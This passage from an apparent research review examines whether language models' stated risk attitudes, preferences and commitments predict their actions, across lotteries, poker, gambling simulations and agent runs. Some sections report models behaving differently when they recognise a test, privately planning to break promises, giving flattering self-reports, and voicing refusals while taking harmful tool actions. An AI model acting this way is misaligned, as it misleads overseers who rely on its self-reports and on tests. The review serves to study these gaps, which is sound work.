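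Discarding neutral answers can also remove whole models from a study. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of their general questions, even though the prompts allowed only two answers. They suggest that it learned in training to avoid committing to principles people could criticise. It may instead have had no general preference to report, and its answers are consistent with either explanation.

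### Inferring priorities from decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used medical decisions to infer models' preferences. Each case described a patient who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood problems. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked it for the probability *p* that the patient had the condition.

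They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions:

- Diagnosing the condition has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm.
- Ruling it out has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed illness.
- Deferring has a fixed cost.

The method assumes that a model usually, but not always, picks the option with the lowest expected cost. The chance of each choice is proportional to e^(−expected cost), and the researchers find the costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs can be interpreted.

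For example, suppose a model never defers, and diagnoses an illness whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. It is acting as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm, because at 20% the expected harms are equal (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). If its stated ratio is nine to one, that ratio implies a diagnosis at any probability above 10%. Predictions based on the stated ratio would then be wrong for every patient between 10% and 20%, whom the model would not diagnose with the illness.

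Yamin and colleagues asked models for their costs both in general and with a particular case in mind. The table shows how many of each model's decisions match the costs it reported, and how many match the costs fitted to its decisions.

| Model | Reported in general | Reported for a case | Fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
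| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Choosing one of the three options at random would match a third of decisions on average, so the self-reports of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were worse than guessing. All the models tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm.

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers tested them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs were barely better than the costs it reported for a case. Testing on the same decisions doesn't explain why the other models' self-reports matched so few decisions, and neither does forced choice, since a model could always defer. Small errors in the stated probabilities don't explain it either, because adding random errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. One remaining possibility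 is that the models struggled to express their priorities as exact ratios.

The decisions also depended on the prompt. When it included a probability, the models deferred less often, and newly fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of their decisions. A self-report that matched a model's decisions under one prompt could therefore be wrong under another.

### Answers that sound good

Like people, models tend to give answers that others would approve of, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire, with questions presented one at a time or in batches. With 20 questions at once, its scores averaged 1.20 human standard deviations closer to the approved end of each trait than with one at a time. Telling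 the model that it was taking a personality test had about as much effect as showing it five questions together. Some of the shift might have come from a habit of agreeing with statements, but about half remained when the researchers reversed the wording of the items.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar pattern when four models answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models reported better health or healthier habits when they saw the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but the model also reported drinking more. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt could change answers even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

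Newer models can still make themselves look good on rating scales. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave 50 personas to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The second instruction significantly shifted the ratings in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead compared pairs of equally flattering statements, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The experiment shows how easily answers in each format can be distorted, but it doesn't measure the distortion in ordinary answers, since models may flatter themselves less when nobody asks them to.

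These comparisons used a seven-point scale, so a model could express a weak preference or none, which avoids the main problem with a forced choice between two options. But the comparison scores reflected the intended personas somewhat less accurately than the ratings did, perhaps because 30 comparisons gave half as many answers as 60 ratings.

Putting a question into a detailed story may not make models less prone to socially desirable answers, although it does for people in surveys. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) gave such stories to eleven open models. The models trained to follow instructions rated marginalised groups more favourably, even though less explicit tests still found bias against those groups. Training may target prejudice more heavily than attitudes to risk, so stories about gambling might distort answers less.

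This bias can hide a link between answers and behaviour if training pushes all models towards the same approved answer. Their scores then bunch together, and random error accounts for more of the remaining differences. If the bias instead moved every model's score by the same amount, the correlation across models wouldn't change. Suppose the real differences in scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured behaviour would then appear as about 0.45. If the real differences shrank to a third of their size and the error stayed the same, it would appear as about 0.28.

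Personality scores show some evidence of bunching. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found that differences between them accounted for only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores. Comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggest that the training moved scores towards desirable traits. Bunching could help explain why every model in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study rated itself below the middle of the impulsiveness scale.

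The bias can also change how models rank, because it affects some models more than others. When Salecha and colleagues increased the number of questions from one to ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations and Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29. This variation will usually weaken a real correlation between what models say and what they do, but it could create a false one if the bias also affects the behavioural test. A model with a strong tendency to give approved answers might call itself careful and choose the careful option in an obvious test of caution, without being careful in ordinary use.

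### Recognising a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them (evaluation awareness). A questionnaire is easy to recognise as a test, whereas an agent run can look much more like ordinary work. If recognition changes only the questionnaire answers, it could hide a real link between a model's usual risk attitude and its behaviour as an agent.

Recognising a test can push models in different directions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may try harder to pass, but may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real will happen. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found some support for the second effect in a study of 37 open models, where describing a harmful request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals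 by 5.8 percentage points. If hypothetical framing had a similar effect on gambles, imaginary stakes would make models look more willing to take risks than they are, much as they did with Holt and Laury's human subjects.

Other experiments looked at cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that they reduced covert misbehaviour. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that the remarks had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. The size of the effect may depend on the model and the task.

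A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never mentioned testing in simulated agent scenarios, but warns that a model could act on a suspicion it never writes down. Further training can also make remarks about testing more common. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, OLMo-3.1 made nearly twice as many as OLMo-3, although the two models differ only in how long one stage of reinforcement learning lasted. A questionnaire checked against one version's behaviour might therefore need checking again for the next.

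If the questionnaire and the behavioural task are both obvious tests, models that recognise them could create a false link between stated and observed risk-taking. Suppose some models become more cautious whenever they notice a test and others don't. The first group would report more caution and turn fewer cards in a card game, so the two measures would correlate across models even if all of them took the same risks in ordinary use. Running the questionnaire and the game in separate sessions wouldn't remove this correlation, because a model can recognise either test without seeing the other.

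## Does a risk attitude persist when decisions unfold over many steps?

Over thousands of poker hands, some models play boldly and others cautiously, and most keep their style when their opponents change. But the risk a model takes also depends on how it learned the odds, how much it has left to bet, and whether it can change its bet after a loss. Nearly all this evidence comes from games and short simulations. No published study appears to have checked whether a model's answers to a risk questionnaire or its choices between lotteries predict what it does in a long agent run.

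### What changes when one decision follows another

In an agent run, each decision changes the balance at risk in the next, so an agent's risk attitude can seem to change even when it is fixed.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total balance, and every day it gets the same offer, an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. The gamble gains $5 on average. When the agent has $100, accepting gives an average utility of 0.5 × √160 + 0.5 × √50, or about 9.86. Refusing gives √100, or 10, so it refuses. Later, steady income raises its balance to $400. Accepting now gives about 20.08 and refusing gives 20, so it accepts. It starts accepting once its balance passes about $151. Someone reading the log would see the agent become more willing to gamble, although its utility function never changed.

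Measuring risk-taking by the share of an agent's balance that it bets can also mislead. An agent that bets $10 every round bets 10% of its balance when it has $100 and 20% when it has $50, so it appears to take more risk as it loses, even though its bet never changes.

Small risks also add up. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of an irreversible failure at each step has an 87% chance of at least one failure in 200 steps, compared with 18% for an agent that accepts a 0.1% chance. Gambles with even odds, like those in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark, can't distinguish these two agents.

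Agents can recover from many mistakes, so a successful run doesn't show that each step was careful. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training agents on whole runs did not consistently improve their individual actions. The benefit was clearer late in long runs and after something had gone wrong. The paper warns that this is especially concerning when actions can't be undone, as in some financial and database work.

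### Learning the odds from outcomes

Most lotteries state their odds, but an agent often has to infer them from past outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky studied this in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each player chose between the same two options 100 times without knowing the odds, and saw what both options had paid after every choice. The table shows two of the four games, in which the safe option always paid zero.

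| Risky option | Average payoff | People choosing it | Models choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of gaining 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | −0.1 | 71% | 74% to 90% |
| 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of gaining 10 | +0.1 | 28% | 14% to 49% |

In the first game the players look risk-seeking because they accept a small average loss to gamble, and in the second they look risk-averse. A simpler explanation for both results is that the players acted as if the rare outcome were even rarer than it was.

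This has a cruder explanation in the models than in people. Across the four games, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched the option that had paid more on the previous trial, compared with 67% of people's choices. A player who always chose that option would take the risky one about 90% of the time in the first game and 10% in the second. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option on the next trial, but this effect had almost disappeared one trial later.

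Both models are old, and Ge and colleagues found that some newer ones do better. They presented their gambles to 20 models in two ways. One version stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. The other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs and left the model to work out the odds. People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience instead of a description, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. These models read the payoff histories without making the choices that produced them, so the researchers call the difference a description–history gap.

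The gap was much larger for the leading conversational models than for the leading reasoning models. When they had only a history, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to expected value, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved somewhat further away, and the conversational models moved far from it. Most of the open reasoning models also had large gaps, especially those with about 7 billion parameters, so training for reasoning did not always prevent a large gap. The 360 people in the study, by contrast, chose closer to expected value when they saw histories.

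Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula to the choices, with a risk parameter that is 1 for a risk-neutral chooser and higher for a risk-seeking one. For GPT-5.1, the parameter was 0.87 with stated odds and 1.01 with histories. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a conversational model, it rose from 0.93 to 1.57, which would be a change from slightly risk-averse to clearly risk-seeking. The formula fits Gemini's choices from histories loosely, so 1.57 is an uncertain estimate.

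Some of the gap may be reasonable. A model that sees $100 in 15 of 20 past payoffs has reason to estimate a 75% chance, even when the true figure is 70%. But this doesn't explain why the conversational models changed so much more than the reasoning models. The conversational models' choices in lotteries with stated odds are probably a poor guide to how they will act when they have to learn the odds.

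### Chasing losses

People sometimes take more risk after a loss and sometimes less. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe research suggesting that this depends on whether the loss has been settled. Someone who still holds a share that has fallen may gamble to get back to even, but tends to become more careful after selling it at a loss.

Walsh and Barkett gave models short stories about earlier gains and losses, then asked them to bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The models bet more after larger settled losses than after a small one, the opposite of what people do. However, each model only read about the loss in a single prompt.

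In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models $100 of simulated money and let them play a slot machine or stop. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average, and a player maximising expected value would stop at once. When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%.

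Larger bets could explain part of that increase. To find out what else mattered, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% |

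Bankruptcy became common only when the model could change its bet after each result. It usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed at $70, but played about 16 rounds when it could change its bet. Loss chasing may not explain the whole difference. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama placed no bet in 44 of 100 fixed-stake games, so fixing the stake also affected whether it started to gamble. Gemma-2-9B's bankruptcy rate rose less in that repeat, from 1% to 15%.

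Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing as the increase in the share of its balance that a model bet after a loss. This share rose by 58% when the models chose how much to bet. It also rose by 10% when every bet was $10, because the balance had shrunk, so only the difference between the two figures can reflect a change in the model's betting.

The models also took more risk when they had a goal. In a second task, they could stop or choose one of three losing gambles. The most and least variable gambles had the same average loss. When the prompt told the models to set their own target, they chose the most variable gamble 38–42% of the time, compared with 26–32% without that instruction. They also raised the target during play in almost half the games. Agents usually have a goal, so a lottery without one may understate the risks they will take.

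### The same rank order in three tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, argue that a model's risk attitude carries over between very different jobs. They gave three tasks to six models and 100 people:

- Steer a drone across a grid in up to 100 moves, while a hidden wind pushes it off course.
- Watch a simulated patient's vital signs over 9 to 12 updates, and assign one of five levels of urgency.
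- Read 60 past prices for each of three assets, and divide a portfolio among them.

Each model did each task 100 times, and the researchers cleared its memory between trials.

A model might fly carefully because it avoids danger or because it overestimates the danger. To separate the two, the researchers asked the model to rate the danger from 0 to 100 in every trial. They also sorted its decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). For each model and task, they then fitted a curve that predicts the average category at each danger score. The curve's average height is their measure of risk attitude. For example, if two models both give a market a score of 60, but one puts 10% of its money into the most volatile asset and the other puts in 40%, the second model's curve is higher at 60.

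The table ranks the models from the most cautious (1) to the most aggressive (6).

| Model | Rank in both triage and portfolio | Rank in drone task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order every time. Sun and colleagues report this as a Kendall's W of 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With all six models, the ranks give a W of about 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

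Grok 4 was one of the less consistent models when the researchers repeated identical trials, but that is a weak reason to leave it out. Qwen3 Max's danger scores varied even more on average, and it stayed in the analysis.

Still, the order of the other five is unlikely to be a coincidence. Three random rankings of five models would have a 1 in 14,400 chance of all matching. Being able to choose which of the six models to leave out would raise that chance to at most about 1 in 2,400. Most of these models therefore seem to have some stable characteristic, but it may not be a risk attitude.

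The models may instead use the danger scale differently. Suppose two models would invest identically in any given market, but one consistently gives higher danger scores. When both report a score of 60, the model that gives higher scores is in a calmer market, so it invests more boldly. Its curve would be higher in every task, even though both models would act alike in the same market.

The timing of the scores is another problem. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight, with access to a record of its moves and collisions, so a reckless flight could have raised the score. In the portfolio task, the model gave its score and its investments in the same reply, so the score could have influenced the investments, as Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaires influenced later play. The scores also measure how dangerous a situation seems to the model rather than how willing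 it is to take risks, so the study doesn't test whether a self-reported attitude predicts behaviour.

Of the three tasks, the drone flight is the most like an agent run, because each move determines the drone's position for the next. Triage and the portfolio task ranked all six models identically, but each had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the drone task. With six models, that figure is too imprecise to rule out either a strong relationship or no relationship. Still, Grok 4 was the most cautious model in the portfolio task and flew the drone the most aggressively.

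### Stable styles at the poker table

Poker provides many more decisions per model. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play Texas Hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips into the pot, and how often it raised the bet, before the shared cards appeared.

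When six copies of the same model played poker against each other, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. When the six models played each other, four kept roughly the same style, but GPT-5.4, the most aggressive, became more aggressive, and Gemini, the most cautious, became more cautious.

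*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) also found distinct styles when six models played 5,000 hands at mixed tables. GPT-5 mini played aggressively, and its results varied widely.

Rong and colleagues then raised the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for each increase.

| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
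|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Five of the six models became more cautious as the cost rose, but Gemini barely changed. The researchers point out that a model can look stable either because its play already suits the situation or because it ignores a change that should matter. An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), shows the second possibility more clearly. People bet much more when the stated odds improved, but two of the models bet around 90% of what they had whatever the odds were.

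In another test, Rong and colleagues gave one player only 500 or 100 chips and the others 1,000. When they were short of chips, most models entered fewer hands rather than gambling desperately to catch up, much as the square-root agent refuses the $50 gamble when it is poor. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results, because these players started with a small stack and had not just lost a large one.

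The poker prompts described only the current hand, including the players' chips, so a model couldn't see what had happened in earlier hands. The stable styles therefore show that a model treats similar situations in similar ways, but not how it would respond to its own history, such as seeing that it had lost the last ten hands.

Entering many hands may also reflect good play more than a taste for risk. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, perhaps because entering many hands works well against opponents who fold often. The study included no questionnaire or lottery, so it can't show whether either measure would have identified GPT-5.4 as the boldest player.

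### Testing a risk measure against a long run

A direct test would measure a model's stated risk attitude and its behavior over a long run, but researchers have studied these separately. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models an investor questionnaire 100 times each. The GPT model scored as moderately aggressive, and Gemini and Llama as moderate. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five agents each manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

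Other simulations assign agents a risk attitude instead of measuring one. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to make some agents loss-averse before a simulated year of share trading. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) and *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) also gave their agents risk personas.

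The study closest to a direct test examines beliefs about prices. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created markets in which copies of 14 models traded a stock for 20 rounds. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and its holdings carried over between rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 units per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14 units. In every round, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast the price and placed orders.

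The forecasts predicted the trades well, and the two were much more closely linked than in studies of human investors. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is partly because the forecast is already in the model's context when it trades, where it works like an instruction. A forecast from a separate session might predict the trades much less well. Forecasts also differ from risk attitudes, since two agents who expect the same price may be willing to stake different amounts on it.

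Agents were also more likely to sell a share when its price was above what they had paid for it, even after the researchers accounted for the agents' forecasts. Human investors do the same, although the price they paid for a share has no bearing on its future price. A lottery offered to a model with no holdings could not reveal this effect of past purchases.

The money an agent makes over a long run would be a poor measure of its risk attitude. An agent running a vending business may keep little stock because it is cautious or because it misjudged demand, and its later orders depend on how much cash its earlier ones left. A direct test would need to compare agents' choices when they have similar balances and similar information about the odds.

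## Do tool-using agents act on the preferences and commitments they state?

Agents nearly always carry out a decision they have just stated, but their general preferences and promises predict their actions much less reliably. The studies behind this answer asked models which causes they favour, whether they would follow rules, or what they planned to do next. None measured a risk attitude, so although the results show whether and where models' statements tend to match their actions, they can't show whether an agent that calls itself cautious will make a backup before deleting a folder. Some of the studies used multiple-choice questions or single replies instead of agent runs.

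### From stated preferences to advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one of the most careful tests. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models about 72 entities that a person might donate to. (The paper identifies the models only by letter, and its published prompts omit the kind of entity.) For each of the 2,556 possible pairs, each model chose the entity with the more positive impact on the world. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, from best to worst for the world. The ranking implied by the pairwise choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model.

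The researchers then gave the models other tasks in separate sessions, so that the first answers could not prime the later ones. For each model, the table shows the rank correlation across entities between its pairwise preferences and its later behaviour. A positive correlation means that the model favoured the entities it had rated higher.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
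| Advice on which of two entities to give to | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fewer refusals to advise | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The correlations for advice are far higher than any in the research on risk, but the two questions are almost the same. A model that thinks people should give to whichever entity does the most good will name the same one both times. The $100,000 prompt even asked for larger amounts for "more useful" entities. These correlations are therefore closer to parallel-forms reliability (agreement between two versions of the same test) than to a forecast of new behaviour.

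Refusals are a better test, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers sent each question again until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when a question involved entities they had rated lower. However, the correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 are for totals over many questions. On individual questions, the ratings of the two entities explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts, so a stated preference can predict a single reply poorly even when it predicts the pattern across thousands of replies.

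### Does a preference change how well an agent works?

Each reading question asked for a yes or no answer about a short passage, and the user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly. Models B and C were more accurate when they preferred the entity, model D tended to be less accurate, and A and E showed no clear relationship. The effect was tiny even for model C, whose accuracy rose fairly consistently with preference (a correlation of 0.64) but only from 88.9% for the entities it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most.

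Slama and colleagues also tested the models as agents, using each model's five most and five least preferred entities. The agents could run commands, write Python code and search the web. They attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistant work, and 16 security puzzles from Cybench. Each model made five attempts per task and entity, for a total of 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs. No model did significantly better or worse for the entities it preferred.

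This result is evidence against a large effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Suppose that 70% of GAIA runs succeed and that the runs are independent. The standard error of the difference between the two groups of 1,325 runs is then:

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,325) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 5 points. For Cybench, with a success rate of 80%, it would be about 8 points. Detecting a difference as small as model C's on the reading questions would take roughly 90,000 GAIA runs in each group. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their agent tests had little statistical power. They also chose Cybench tasks that models usually solve, so extra effort could have improved the results only slightly, though poor effort could still have visibly lowered them.

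Another possible objection is that extra effort might not improve results on these tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) checked that it did on theirs. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit it. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

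| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to and worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect changes in quality, and the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. But the models' own preferences made no detectable difference to how well they wrote.

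However, the quality of a model's work may not reveal its preferences. Developers train models to help every user as well as they can, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh any preference between causes. A model's choice of tasks should show its preferences more clearly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) let 20 models choose between two tasks and then made them start the one they had chosen. The models tended to prefer technical and scientific work to real estate, and they chose shorter versions more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The study did not compare these choices with what the models said about themselves in a separate session, so it doesn't show whether a questionnaire could have predicted them.

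A risk attitude, like a preference, is a tendency to choose one option over another. The finding that preferences don't improve essays or puzzle-solving is therefore only weak evidence about whether a stated risk attitude predicts an agent's choices.

### Self-described personality and real agent runs

The largest comparison of self-reports with agent runs is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents work rather than how well they perform. The researchers collected 345,667 published records of agents doing tasks such as programming, research and customer service, and analysed 27,803 of them from 80 models. They removed the average effects of the task and of the software that connects a model to its tools, then kept only features of behaviour that were stable, carried over between tasks and differed between models.

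These features formed six groups, or factors. Agents high on the "planful" factor, for example, state what they will do next at almost every step, while "deliberate" agents analyse each result before acting. Some models have a recognisable way of working, as the poker studies also found. But the six factors barely correlated with the models' scores on a Big Five questionnaire, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Planfulness correlated at 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness, the trait it most resembles.

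The reported significance levels imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score. With that many models, two unrelated measures would produce correlations with an average size of about 0.10 by chance, so 0.11 is close to what we would expect if the questionnaire carried no information. The individual correlations are less conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for planfulness and conscientiousness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the 0.30 that Zhao and colleagues report for people.

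None of the six factors is a risk attitude. An agent could state a plan at every step and still plan something reckless. But the study is the closest available template for a direct test of risk questionnaires, because it used real agent runs and compared many models. Researchers could search the same kind of records for risky actions, such as overwriting a file without first making a copy.

### When every model promises to follow the rules

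A commitment is more specific than a personality trait, so it might predict behaviour better. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested commitments to follow workplace rules in 12 regulated fields. They first asked a model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In the same session, they gave it a scenario with several possible actions, then pushed back against its choice with a deadline, a manager's demand or an argument that the rule didn't apply. Another language model rated the original commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied.

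The commitment scored at least 4 in all 5,760 runs. The table shows the results when the model also had a description of itself as a rule-following assistant and three invented memories of resisting pressure.

| Model | Average commitment (out of 5) | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% |

In one sense the commitments were accurate, since the models kept them about 94% to 97% of the time. But they don't help predict which runs will break the rule. Every run had a strong commitment, so the share of strongly committed runs that broke the rule is the same as the share of all runs that did. The correlation between commitment and compliance is also undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the standard deviation of the commitments, which is zero when every run counts simply as "strong".

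A model's stated commitment can also fail to reveal a change in its behaviour. Without the description and memories, Gemma broke the rules in about 9% of runs, up from 2.9% with them, but it still expressed strong commitment every time.

The average scores do vary slightly, and they rank the three models in the same order as their compliance. This hints that a finer scale could be informative, but three models would line up this way by chance one time in six. Kang and colleagues suggest asking about the details of a particular policy instead, which might produce more varied answers. Risk questionnaires also need varied answers, because an item about being careful with other people's files can't distinguish careful models from careless ones if every model claims to be careful.

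These scenarios were multiple-choice questions, so the models did not act through tools and their choices had no consequences. A 5% failure rate would matter more in an agent run, where small risks add up over many decisions.

A model may break a commitment because it never meant to keep it, because it gave in to pressure, or because it lacked the means to keep it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that models readily break public promises for gain in one-off games, but the researchers assigned the promises, so those games don't test whether a model's own statements are sincere. In the repeated games described in *When Agents Lie* (2026), models make their own promises and plan in private before acting, and the private plans can reveal whether a model intended to break its promise from the start. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines the third case, in which an agent promises something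 its tools or memory don't allow. A questionnaire about intentions could at best detect the first two cases, because only those are failures of intention.

### Refusing in words while acting

An agent can also contradict itself within a single reply. It produces both text for the user and tool calls, and safety training that affects one may not affect the other. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to access patient records but retrieves them when it has the right tool.

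*Lumen-bench* (2026) measures how often models take a harmful action while expressing a refusal or an ethical objection. This happened in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. The rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, but about 1% for GPT-4.1. Those two Llama models account for roughly half of all the mismatches. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so no rate can be calculated for them.

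These percentages leave out every case in which a model refused and then did nothing, so we can't use them to judge how far to trust a refusal. Including those cases would lower the share of refusals that came with a harmful action, perhaps by a lot.

### A stated decision and the next action

Results are more favourable in poker. In Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models wrote their reasoning, put their decision on a labelled line, and then submitted an action. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

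The measured mismatch between a model's stated decision and its action depends heavily on how the researcher identifies the stated decision. When a program inferred it from phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often selected an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. Some reported gaps between what models say and what they do may therefore come from misreading what they say.

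The stated decision and the action were also part of the same reply, so the model only had to repeat what it had written a few words earlier. A decision stated this late is useful to a monitor that can block the action, but it is little help to a developer who wants to use a questionnaire to predict behaviour a month later.

The models' reasoning was a less reliable guide to their decisions. In a second test, the models wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and their decision. The pot odds are the amount needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call. A call breaks even when the chance of winning equals the pot odds. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required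 a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

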